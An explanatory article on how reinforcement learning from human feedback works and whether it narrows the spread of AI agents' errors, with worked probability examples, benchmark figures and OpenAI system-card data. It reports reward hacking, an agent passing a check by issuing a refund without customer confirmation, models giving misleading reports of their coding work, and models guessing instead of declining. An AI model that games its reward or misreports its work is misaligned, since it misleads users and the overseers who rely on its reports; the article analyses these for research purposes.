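# Training AI agents on human feedback: does it reduce the variance of their errors in use?

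## How training on human feedback works, and what error variance means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from people's judgements. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of text drawn mostly from the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with governors, senators and a deadline in an online gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained with RLHF and other methods after pretraining, names Bush, gives his dates in office and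 stops.

Developers now use related methods to train agents, which are models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools such as a customer database or by acting in some other environment. People who use an agent care how often it fails, but also about the spread of its failures: whether the same request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, whether some kinds of task fail every time, and how bad the worst case is. Feedback training could lower the failure rate without narrowing the spread, or narrow the spread while raising the failure rate. Either outcome can follow from the arithmetic of the method, depending on the judgements the agent learns from.

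### From demonstrations to a reward model

Most later work follows the pattern of InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This gives the later steps a model that at least attempts the task.

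In the second step, the model produced several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, since K answers form K(K−1)/2 pairs. The team used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how people would judge the answer.

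Rankings have to become numbers somehow, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 0.1 higher has a 52.5% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P(chosen answer preferred), which is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes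 nothing.

People disagree about which answer is better, so the reward model is trained on conflicting judgments. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices with about 70% accuracy.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts the team used for this step had no human labels. Nobody reads the answers during training, so human judgement influences the model only through the reward model's scores, which also reflect any errors the reward model has learned.

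### The objective and its solution

The training does not chase the reward alone. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

where p is the model under training and p₀ is the starting model, the one that learned from demonstrations. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives. It equals zero when the two models behave identically, and grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that the starting model seldom gave. The number β sets the price of drifting away.

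*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the KL penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty also guards against errors in the reward model, which is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that staying near the starting model helps to prevent the trained model from exploiting those errors.

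The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model gives answer y with probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put the formula back into the objective. For any candidate model, the objective then equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between that candidate and this solution. The first part is fixed and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating: the starting model is the prior, and exp(r/β) plays the part of the evidence.

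The update multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer to which that model gives no probability never appears, however good it is. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way around this, describes the result as limited exploration within what the starting model already does. The update also changes the odds between any two answers by a factor of exp(reward gap/β), so when β is small, even a small reward gap can change the odds greatly.

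### One question, three answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, gives a plausible but wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives nonsense the other 20%. With β set at 0.05, we can compare two sets of rewards, one accurate and one slightly off.

| Answer | Before training | After, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 | After, with rewards 0.9, 1.0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 99.997% | 18% |
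| Plausible but wrong | 30% | 0.003% | 82% |
| Nonsense | 20% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

When rewards are accurate, the correct answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the wrong answer's. At this β, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so both errors and their variation almost disappear.

In the last column the wrong answer leads by 0.1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this means raters choose it over the correct one 52.5% of the time, perhaps because it reads a little better. Someone auditing the labels would need about 1,500 comparisons of this one pair to distinguish that preference from chance. Yet the factor is e², or 7.4, which raises the wrong answer from 30% to 82%.

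Training has made the model more consistent. The chance that it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice has risen from 38% to 70%, but its error rate has also risen, from 50% to 82%. Before training, a user could have found the right answer by asking many times and taking the most common answer. After training, the most common answer is wrong, so asking more times makes the wrong answer look better supported.

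The effect also depends on how strongly the training optimizes for the reward. With the same flawed rewards and β at 0.5, the correct answer's share rises from 50% to 56%, because mild optimization mostly removes nonsense answers, which the raters judged correctly. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.2, the share falls back to 50%, so the same reward can help at first and do damage later.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw something similar at Anthropic, which they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the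 held-out one. Since both learned from the same pool of raters, the test could not reveal a mistake they shared, such as the tilt in the example.

Exploiting a reward in this way is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Bai and colleagues give an example of a reward that could encourage it. One of their test questions was how US presidential elections work. The better response was an admission of not knowing, and the worse one was a fluent account with wrong numbers, but the reward model scored the fluent account much higher. People had written both responses, so they differed from the model outputs on which the reward model had trained. A model in training might never have produced the fluent account, but it is the type of error in the last column of the table.

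The formula gives the result that training would reach if it ran long enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this reweighting an idealised form of the real procedure. Bai and colleagues set their penalty weight at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. At that value the formula predicts that the model will give one answer almost every time, but actual training ends long before that point. The example is therefore good evidence about the direction of the effect but poor evidence about its size, so how much variety real models lose has to be measured.

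### Other sources of the training signal

Developers have several alternatives to this pipeline, and they differ in how much human judgement they contain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the solution above to express the reward as β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry gap. This leaves a loss that the developer can apply directly to the language model, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO counts as training on human feedback because it uses the same human comparisons and has the same ideal solution, so it would also have the 52.5% tilt.

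With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons. People still write the rubric that this model applies, but they don't judge each pair themselves, so what Rafailov and colleagues call "weak supervision" is at best indirect human feedback.

Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as running unit tests on code or inspecting the final state of a database, so they do not count as human feedback. The reward is typically 1 or 0 and can go into the same objective. A sound check cannot slightly favour a wrong answer, which removes the danger in the example, but it misses any error it does not test for. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent has told the user what was needed. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's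 confirmation, which breaches the shop's policy. A sound check also does not protect variety. In toy models that generate symbols one after another, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strong pressure from a right-or-wrong reward brought valid outputs to 99.6% while the models' randomness fell towards zero.

The last source is live users. A product can record whether somebody clicks a thumbs-up, keeps a suggested edit or comes back with the same complaint, and its developer can train on those records. This feedback comes from the people whose opinion matters most. But unlike with InstructGPT's raters, nobody screened or instructed these users, and a click may reflect pleasure or haste as easily as correctness. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers' production systems. Their prompts came from a public testing page and from the contractors, who also did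 all of the judging.

Commercial developers combine several training methods. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When a company reports that its new model is more reliable than the old one, it has usually changed several of these components at once.

### What varies when an agent makes errors

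"Variance" in talk about agents can refer to several quantities, and they need not move together.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The error rate is the share of runs that fail, averaged over tasks. Most published scores are success rates, which equal one minus the error rate.

Run-to-run variance is how much the outcome changes when the same agent repeats the same task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can diverge early and end differently. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reset the software to an identical state before each run, but on one expense-claim task an agent built on the model Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

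Between-task variance is how much the success rate differs from one task to another. Closely related is systematic error, an error that the model repeats on most runs, so that running it again does not help. On the same expense claim, an agent built on Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. It had no run-to-run variance at all on that task, and this was no comfort to anyone. The two ideas are still distinct: an agent that fails every task every time has no between-task variance either, and its errors are entirely systematic. (Statisticians have a formal split of error into bias and variance that makes this exact.)

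A standard identity, the law of total variance, ties these together. Score each run 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let q be the agent's chance of success on a given task. Then

total variance = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first term is the variance between runs of the same task, and the second is the variance between tasks. If each run is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is the overall success rate. The total falls from 0.16 to 0.09 whether the success rate rises from 80% to 90% or drops from 80% to 10%. It therefore adds no information beyond the error rate, and the useful information is in how it divides between the two terms.

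Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time in different ways. Agent A has an 80% chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

Two measures show the difference. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the probability that all k succeed. Both are averaged over tasks.

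| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance between runs | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.16 |
| pass@4 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Which agent is better depends on how easily its work can be checked. When checking is easy, as with code that has good tests, Agent A is nearly perfect, because a user can run it four times and keep an attempt that passes. Without a check, it can fail unpredictably on any task. Agent B gains nothing from extra attempts, but its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Feedback training that turned Agent A into Agent B would remove all of the run-to-run variance and leave the error rate unchanged.

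Real agents fall between the two. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, ran a model called Astra at its low-effort setting five times over 50 tasks. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six in none. This is very close to Agent B, with less than a tenth of the variance between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated its coding-agent test five times with GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model. Of 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only in some runs. Even so, its overall quality score barely moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. An average can stay steady while many individual results change from run to run, because the changes cancel out.

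An older result can be read the same way. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of runs in their retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. They correctly took this as a sign of inconsistency. But if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so much of the agent's variance must have been between tasks.

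None of these measures reflects how much harm a failure does, so they miss tail severity, which is the harm from the rarest and worst failures. An agent that fails by not issuing a refund can have the same success rate and pass^k as one that fails by deleting the customer's account. The RLHF objective has a similar weakness because it maximises an average, so a rare disaster's low score is weighted by its small probability. Bai and colleagues suggest in a footnote that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs. Ordinary tests are also too small to detect the rarest failures. An agent with no disasters in 500 runs could still have a disaster rate as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence, which would mean 6,000 disasters in a million runs in use.

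Agents also differ in whether their errors come with a warning. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If Agent B declined the fifth of its tasks that it cannot do, it would be far more useful than if it reported success on them, though a pass-or-fail score would treat the two alike. Reward models can be calibrated in a different sense. Bai and colleagues found that, for reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the difference in score between two answers matched the rate at which people preferred one to the other, but this does not show whether the people were right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency, predictability, robustness to changed conditions and the severity of failures as separate dimensions, and argues that gains in capability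 do not automatically bring gains in reliability.

### What a fair before-and-after test needs

To find out what feedback training does to any of this, a tester has to compare the same model just before and just after that stage, with everything else in training held fixed. The model after supervised fine-tuning is a better baseline than the base model. Much of the difference between a base model and a finished assistant is that the base model's output is not an attempt to answer, as the example of the 2006 president shows, and a few thousand demonstrations might fix that without any human comparisons.

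The tasks also have to be the same, and they can't appear in the training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer supplied both training and test prompts.

The settings need the same care, including the instructions, tools, step limit and, above all, the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. A tester who turns that randomness off will find almost no run-to-run variance in either version. The best setting may also change with training. Bai and colleagues found that people preferred their RLHF models' answers without a common method that excludes unlikely words, and guessed that this was because the models had trained without it.

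Each version needs repeated runs of each task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of tasks landed in more than one band (pass, partial or fail) across the five runs. They also cite a study of 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark, in which the choice of run changed the headline score by up to 6 points, a larger difference than many claimed improvements.

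Five runs are so few that an agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will succeed in all five about a third of the time, so Agent A would look like Agent B on about a third of its tasks. Estimates of pass^k have to allow for this. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Four successes in five runs give a pass^4 estimate of 0.20. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fourth power gives 0.41, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

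Testers also have to remove the effect of any change in the average before they claim a change in spread. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency as pass^3 divided by the single-run success rate. For an agent of type A, this ratio rises from 0.36 to 0.64 when the success rate goes from 60% to 80% on every task, even though the agent is still type A. Sediqin and colleagues recommend the share of total variance that lies between tasks, which is zero in both cases and so does not change just because the average improves. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from different tasks makes differences in difficulty look like differences between agents, so testers using this share to compare versions of an agent have to compare them task by task.

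Training is also partly random, so two training runs on the same data can produce models of different quality. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies the law of total variance to agents improved by an automatic process. One part of the variance in a score comes from testing a fixed agent, and the other comes from which agent the process happened to produce. Repeated tests of the same agent reduce only the first part. To show that feedback training itself reduces the variance of errors, and not just that one trained model was steadier than its predecessor, researchers would have to repeat the training several times, which is expensive, and test every resulting model.

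## OpenAI's chat models: error rates on customers' own prompts

OpenAI has published error rates for its chat models since 2022, some measured on prompts that its customers wrote. These prompts are closer to real use than most benchmark questions. But the published figures are averages over prompts, without repeated runs of the same prompt, and most of the comparisons are between models that differ in much more than their feedback training. The oldest comparison, between InstructGPT and its supervised version, comes closest to isolating the effect of that training.

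### InstructGPT and its supervised version

When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, customers used OpenAI's models through an API, which let their software send prompts and receive answers. The team took at most 200 prompts from each customer. Almost half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and about a quarter were open questions or requests for ideas. Only about 18% involved classification or question answering, which were more common in academic test sets of the time.

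The prompts came from OpenAI's testing page rather than from products in use. People trying out a model may ask different things from people who depend on one. OpenAI also drew its early customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

The contractors who judged the answers were not customers either. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI, and screened them for how well they handled sensitive material. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They could not see how a customer would use an answer, so they had to infer what the customer wanted. They had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might only have learned their particular tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group who had supplied none of the data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

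When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answer over GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. They also chose InstructGPT's answer 73% of the time over that of its supervised version, which is GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations.

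The better of two answers can still be wrong, so preference ratings don't measure how often a model makes errors. To measure errors, the contractors marked invented facts in tasks such as summarization, where the answer has to come from a text in the prompt. Of InstructGPT's answers, 21% contained invented facts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the API and gave scores for all three versions. The supervised version's score is evidence against the conclusion that feedback training halved the error rate.

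| | GPT-3 | Supervised version | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts (text supplied) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The post's 17.2% is slightly below the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the supervised model's rate. Training on demonstrations alone was enough for the whole improvement over GPT-3, and the model that also went through RLHF did worse than the supervised model. The contractors still preferred the RLHF model overall. Only about 9% of the prompts were tasks tied to a supplied text, so a model can win most comparisons while getting worse at those tasks.

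The higher rate has at least two possible explanations. The contractors were told to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. A reward learned under the training instructions could favour a fuller answer over a strictly faithful one. The supervised version may also have written shorter answers, which have fewer places to go wrong. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected it of giving very short or degenerate answers. The published data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

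On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common myths, the order reverses. In a plain question-and-answer format, the largest supervised model gave true answers 52% of the time, but only 27% of its answers were both true and informative. The figures for InstructGPT were 71% and 69%. The supervised model often avoided falsehoods by saying little, so RLHF seems to have helped a great deal here, though the size of the gain is less certain because Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader overstated it.

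In 2024 Lin, Gao and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon and Meta, found that the usual supervised training followed by reinforcement learning did not make models more factually accurate, and often led them to produce more false facts. They traced causes to both stages. Feedback training therefore does not consistently raise or lower factual errors, and InstructGPT's two scores also moved in opposite directions.

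Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of RLHF, because RLHF didn't start from the supervised model that was tested. The tested model had trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. RLHF started from a different supervised run, which made two passes with some pretraining text mixed in, and the RLHF stage added more pretraining text. That starting model may have invented facts more often than the 7.8% baseline, in which case RLHF raised the rate by less than the table suggests, or not at all.

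### The failures that remained

Ouyang and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake that InstructGPT still made. It accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the practice. It hedged on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It also did worse when an instruction contained several constraints.

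The team thought that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and that the reward model had learned this preference. They suspected that the false-premise errors came from a shortage of prompts with false premises in the training data. If they were right, these errors are systematic rather than random, and more training on the same judgements would strengthen the hedging.

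The paper has little on variation between runs. Ouyang and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' word choice for the automatic tests, and the human ratings compare averages. They conclude that InstructGPT is "more reliable and easier to control than GPT-3". That is fair if "reliable" means wrong less often, but they did not test whether InstructGPT is more consistent.

A few of the paper's numbers do bear on spread, including an automatic tool's toxicity scores for the models' text under different instructions. The full-sized GPT-3 scored 0.233 when told to be respectful and 0.285 when told to be biased and offensive. InstructGPT scored 0.196 and 0.400. Feedback training made the text less toxic under the respectful instruction and much more toxic under the offensive one, so the gap between the two grew about fourfold. We would expect this from a model that follows instructions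 better, and it makes the worst outputs depend more on who is giving the instructions.

One test of gender bias measures how a model divides its probability between two sentences that differ only in a pronoun. An even split scores 1 bit of entropy, and a completely one-sided choice scores 0. GPT-3 scored 0.735, the supervised version 0.503 and InstructGPT 0.737. A variant of InstructGPT trained without pretraining text mixed into its RLHF stage scored 0.618. On this test, supervised training on demonstrations made the model's choices more one-sided, and RLHF did not make them any more so. Choosing a pronoun is very different from completing a task, so this is at most a hint that supervised training can account for some of the lost variety that people attribute to RLHF.

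### Production-like prompts: GPT-5 and after

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5, OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. Another language model with web access marked minor and major factual errors in each answer. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with this grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

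OpenAI's card covers gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, and its predecessor, o3. It also covers the faster gpt-5-main and its predecessor, GPT-4o. The rates below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
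| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

These are large improvements. The newer models make fewer claims per answer, which gives them fewer chances to be wrong, but most of the improvements would remain after correcting for this. By the table's figures, gpt-5-main makes roughly 16% fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o and about 38% fewer incorrect claims.

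The grader is a bigger worry because it disagreed with people on 25% of claims, while the measured error rates are only between 4.5% and 13%. This disagreement would be less worrying if the claims that people checked included an unusual number of doubtful ones. If the grader misjudges all models alike, the models' ranking should still be right even if the measured error rates are wrong.

The chart also cannot show whether errors are spread across many answers or concentrated in a few. The two error rates cannot be combined to find out, because the rate per claim includes minor errors and the rate per answer counts only major ones.

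Rates from different system cards are not comparable. Aigazine, a news site, reported figures from the later system card for GPT-5.2. The test again used prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with web access. Aigazine reported that 1.1% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of answers with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. If the report is accurate, GPT-5 Thinking's rate per claim was a quarter of the rate in the first card, while its rate per answer was about 50% higher. Because both cards rated the same generation of model, these differences must come largely from changes to the test or updates to the model. Progress between generations also seems to have been uneven, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

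By September 2026 OpenAI had turned to harder prompts. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it used ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. It measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. OpenAI gives no error rate per claim, and its description of the test does not specify the grader or whether the models could browse the web. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings with little reasoning. It warns that the error rates in this test are much higher than in production.

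How often a model repeats a flagged error is close to a measure of its systematic error, provided that the same model made the original mistake. Comparisons between two models are harder to interpret, because the way the conversations were selected can favour the newer one. Suppose two models each fail every time on a fixed 10% of prompts, and the two sets of prompts are unrelated. On conversations flagged by users of the first model, that model fails every time and the other fails about 10% of the time, though they are equally good in ordinary use. The size of any such effect here depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol. OpenAI recognises the problem elsewhere in the card, where it explains that older models do worse on its set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) partly because the attacks were built to work on earlier models.

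### Crediting feedback training with the gains

OpenAI changed many things besides human feedback between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and between Sol and Astra. It says in the GPT-5 card that it trained the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when relying on their internal knowledge. It also rewarded gpt-5-thinking for reporting that it could not complete impossible tasks. ChatGPT gained a router that selects which model answers each question. OpenAI trains the router partly on user behaviour, such as when people switch models, so human feedback can lower the product's error rate without changing how any single model answers.

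Giving a model tools can reduce its error rate as much as moving to a new generation of model. OpenAI also tested the models on public sets of factual questions, with browsing on and off. When o3 wrote biographies of notable people from memory, 24.2% of its claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing on, the rate was 5.7% (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Browsing cut the rate by 76% with no further training, more than the 65% fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking on production-like prompts.

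A model can also make fewer errors by answering less often. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly without web access. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. OpenAI counts this as an improvement, and for most users it is one, even though the newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers.

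The GPT-5 and Astra results are good evidence that newer ChatGPT models make fewer factual errors on average, and weak evidence about why. Feedback training may have contributed, but OpenAI has not published the before-and-after test of the feedback stage that would show how much.

### Half the errors, with the same worst category

Even a correct average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose customers send 1,000 prompts of three kinds, and a new model halves the number of errors.

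| Kind of prompt | Number | Errors, old model | Errors, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and rewriting | 500 | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) |
| Common questions | 400 | 40 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Obscure facts | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |

A customer who asks only about obscure facts gets no benefit. Error rates also differ more between kinds of prompt than before. If each prompt is assigned the error rate of its kind, the standard deviation across prompts rises from 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Each prompt was run only once, so nobody can tell whether the 20 errors on obscure facts are systematic.

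*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, also notes that a model can have a lower overall rate of invented statements and still be unreliable on some kinds of factual question. The GPT-5 card contains a mild example. On production-like prompts with browsing, gpt-5-main's error rate per claim was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but when writing biographies without browsing, it got 6.9% of claims wrong, against 5.6% for GPT-4o. Because these tests differ in both prompts and tools, they do not prove that the model remained weak on one kind of question in production, but a customer who used it through the API without a search tool could easily have seen no improvement. OpenAI also gave models coding tasks with a built-in obstacle and measured how often they gave misleading reports of their work. The rate fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for gpt-5-thinking, with improvement on 10 of the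 11 types of obstacle.

Some kinds of prompt cause errors in almost every model. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests, divided into 24 categories. When a prompt mentioned a plausible but nonexistent package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, the models treated the package as real 94% of the time. Ten of the twelve prompts of this kind fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Results also differed by 21 percentage points between prompts framed as documentation and prompts framed as questions. InstructGPT's theories about eating socks were an early example of the same failure, and a customer whose work often runs into it would learn little from an average over everyone's prompts.

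## Base models compared with their feedback-trained versions

Researchers can sample a base model and its feedback-trained version many times on the same questions to compare the variation in their answers as well as the averages. One well-known comparison sorted answers as right, wrong or missing. Another measured how many ways a model could plausibly continue its answer. Both compared finished models with base models, so the differences they found include the effects of training on demonstrations as well as human feedback.

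### Right, wrong and avoidant answers

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and BLOOM, from an open scientific collaboration. The models had to add numbers, unscramble anagrams, answer questions about science and the locations of towns and cities, and convert information, such as dates, from one format to another.

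The team wanted to know whether models fail where people expect them to. For each kind of task, they chose a measure of how hard people would find a question, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and checked it against people's own expectations. They put each question to the models in several wordings and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (offering no solution).

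The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers than the early ones. They also avoided far fewer questions, and they got many of the additional questions wrong. For example, suppose a base model answers 30 questions in 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while its tuned version gets 55 right and 40 wrong and avoids 5. Accuracy nearly doubles, but the number of wrong answers that a user might act on also doubles.

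Some of the lost avoidance was probably never caution. A base model can fail to answer by drifting off the subject, and few users would regret losing that. The comparison also mixes the effect of human feedback with other causes. The later GPT models differed from the early ones in their pretraining too, and BLOOM's tuned versions learned from a large collection of written tasks, with no human preferences involved. The closest match in the LLaMA family is between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which came in the same sizes, with RLHF applied to the chat versions. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a news release about the study, the results were similar across the families. If BLOOM lost its avoidance without human feedback, instruction training alone may be enough to cause this.

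The models made errors even on easy questions. According to the news release, there was no "safe zone" in which people could trust a model completely, and the newest models had improved mostly on hard tasks. Such improvement can reduce between-task variance and still leave users worse informed. If a model's success rate stays at 90% on easy questions and rises from 20% to 50% on hard ones, the two rates move closer together. But a user who sees the model solve a hard problem may stop checking its answers to easy ones, where it still fails one time in ten.

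Zhou and colleagues found that tuning made answers more stable across rewordings of a question, though some instability remained at every level of difficulty. A wording that worked well on hard tasks could produce wrong answers on easy ones. People often accepted wrong answers to hard questions as correct, even when they could choose "I'm not sure". These misjudgements matter for feedback training because its reward comes from similar judgements.

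Zhou and colleagues later published examples from four newer models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On the hardest 1% of tasks, the two o1 models often spent between 50 and 140 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers call these examples anecdotal and chose them to illustrate the failures, so the examples show that the failures still happened but not how often. Most of the examples each come from a single conversation, so "mummy" could be a systematic error or a chance one.

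The decline in avoidance is not inevitable. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more questions than the older o4-mini.

### Why a model guesses when unsure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing has the higher average score whenever p is above zero.

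Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing the answer to each of the other 40. If one model responds "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. The other guesses every time and scores about 70 with about 30 errors, so a developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

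Human raters don't assign fixed points, but the same reasoning applies to the average rewards that a reward model learns from them. Let R be the reward for a right answer, W for a wrong one and I for "I don't know". If W is below I, guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when p, the probability of being right, exceeds (I − W)/(R − W). If W is above I, guessing always has the higher expected reward. The numbers in this table are invented.

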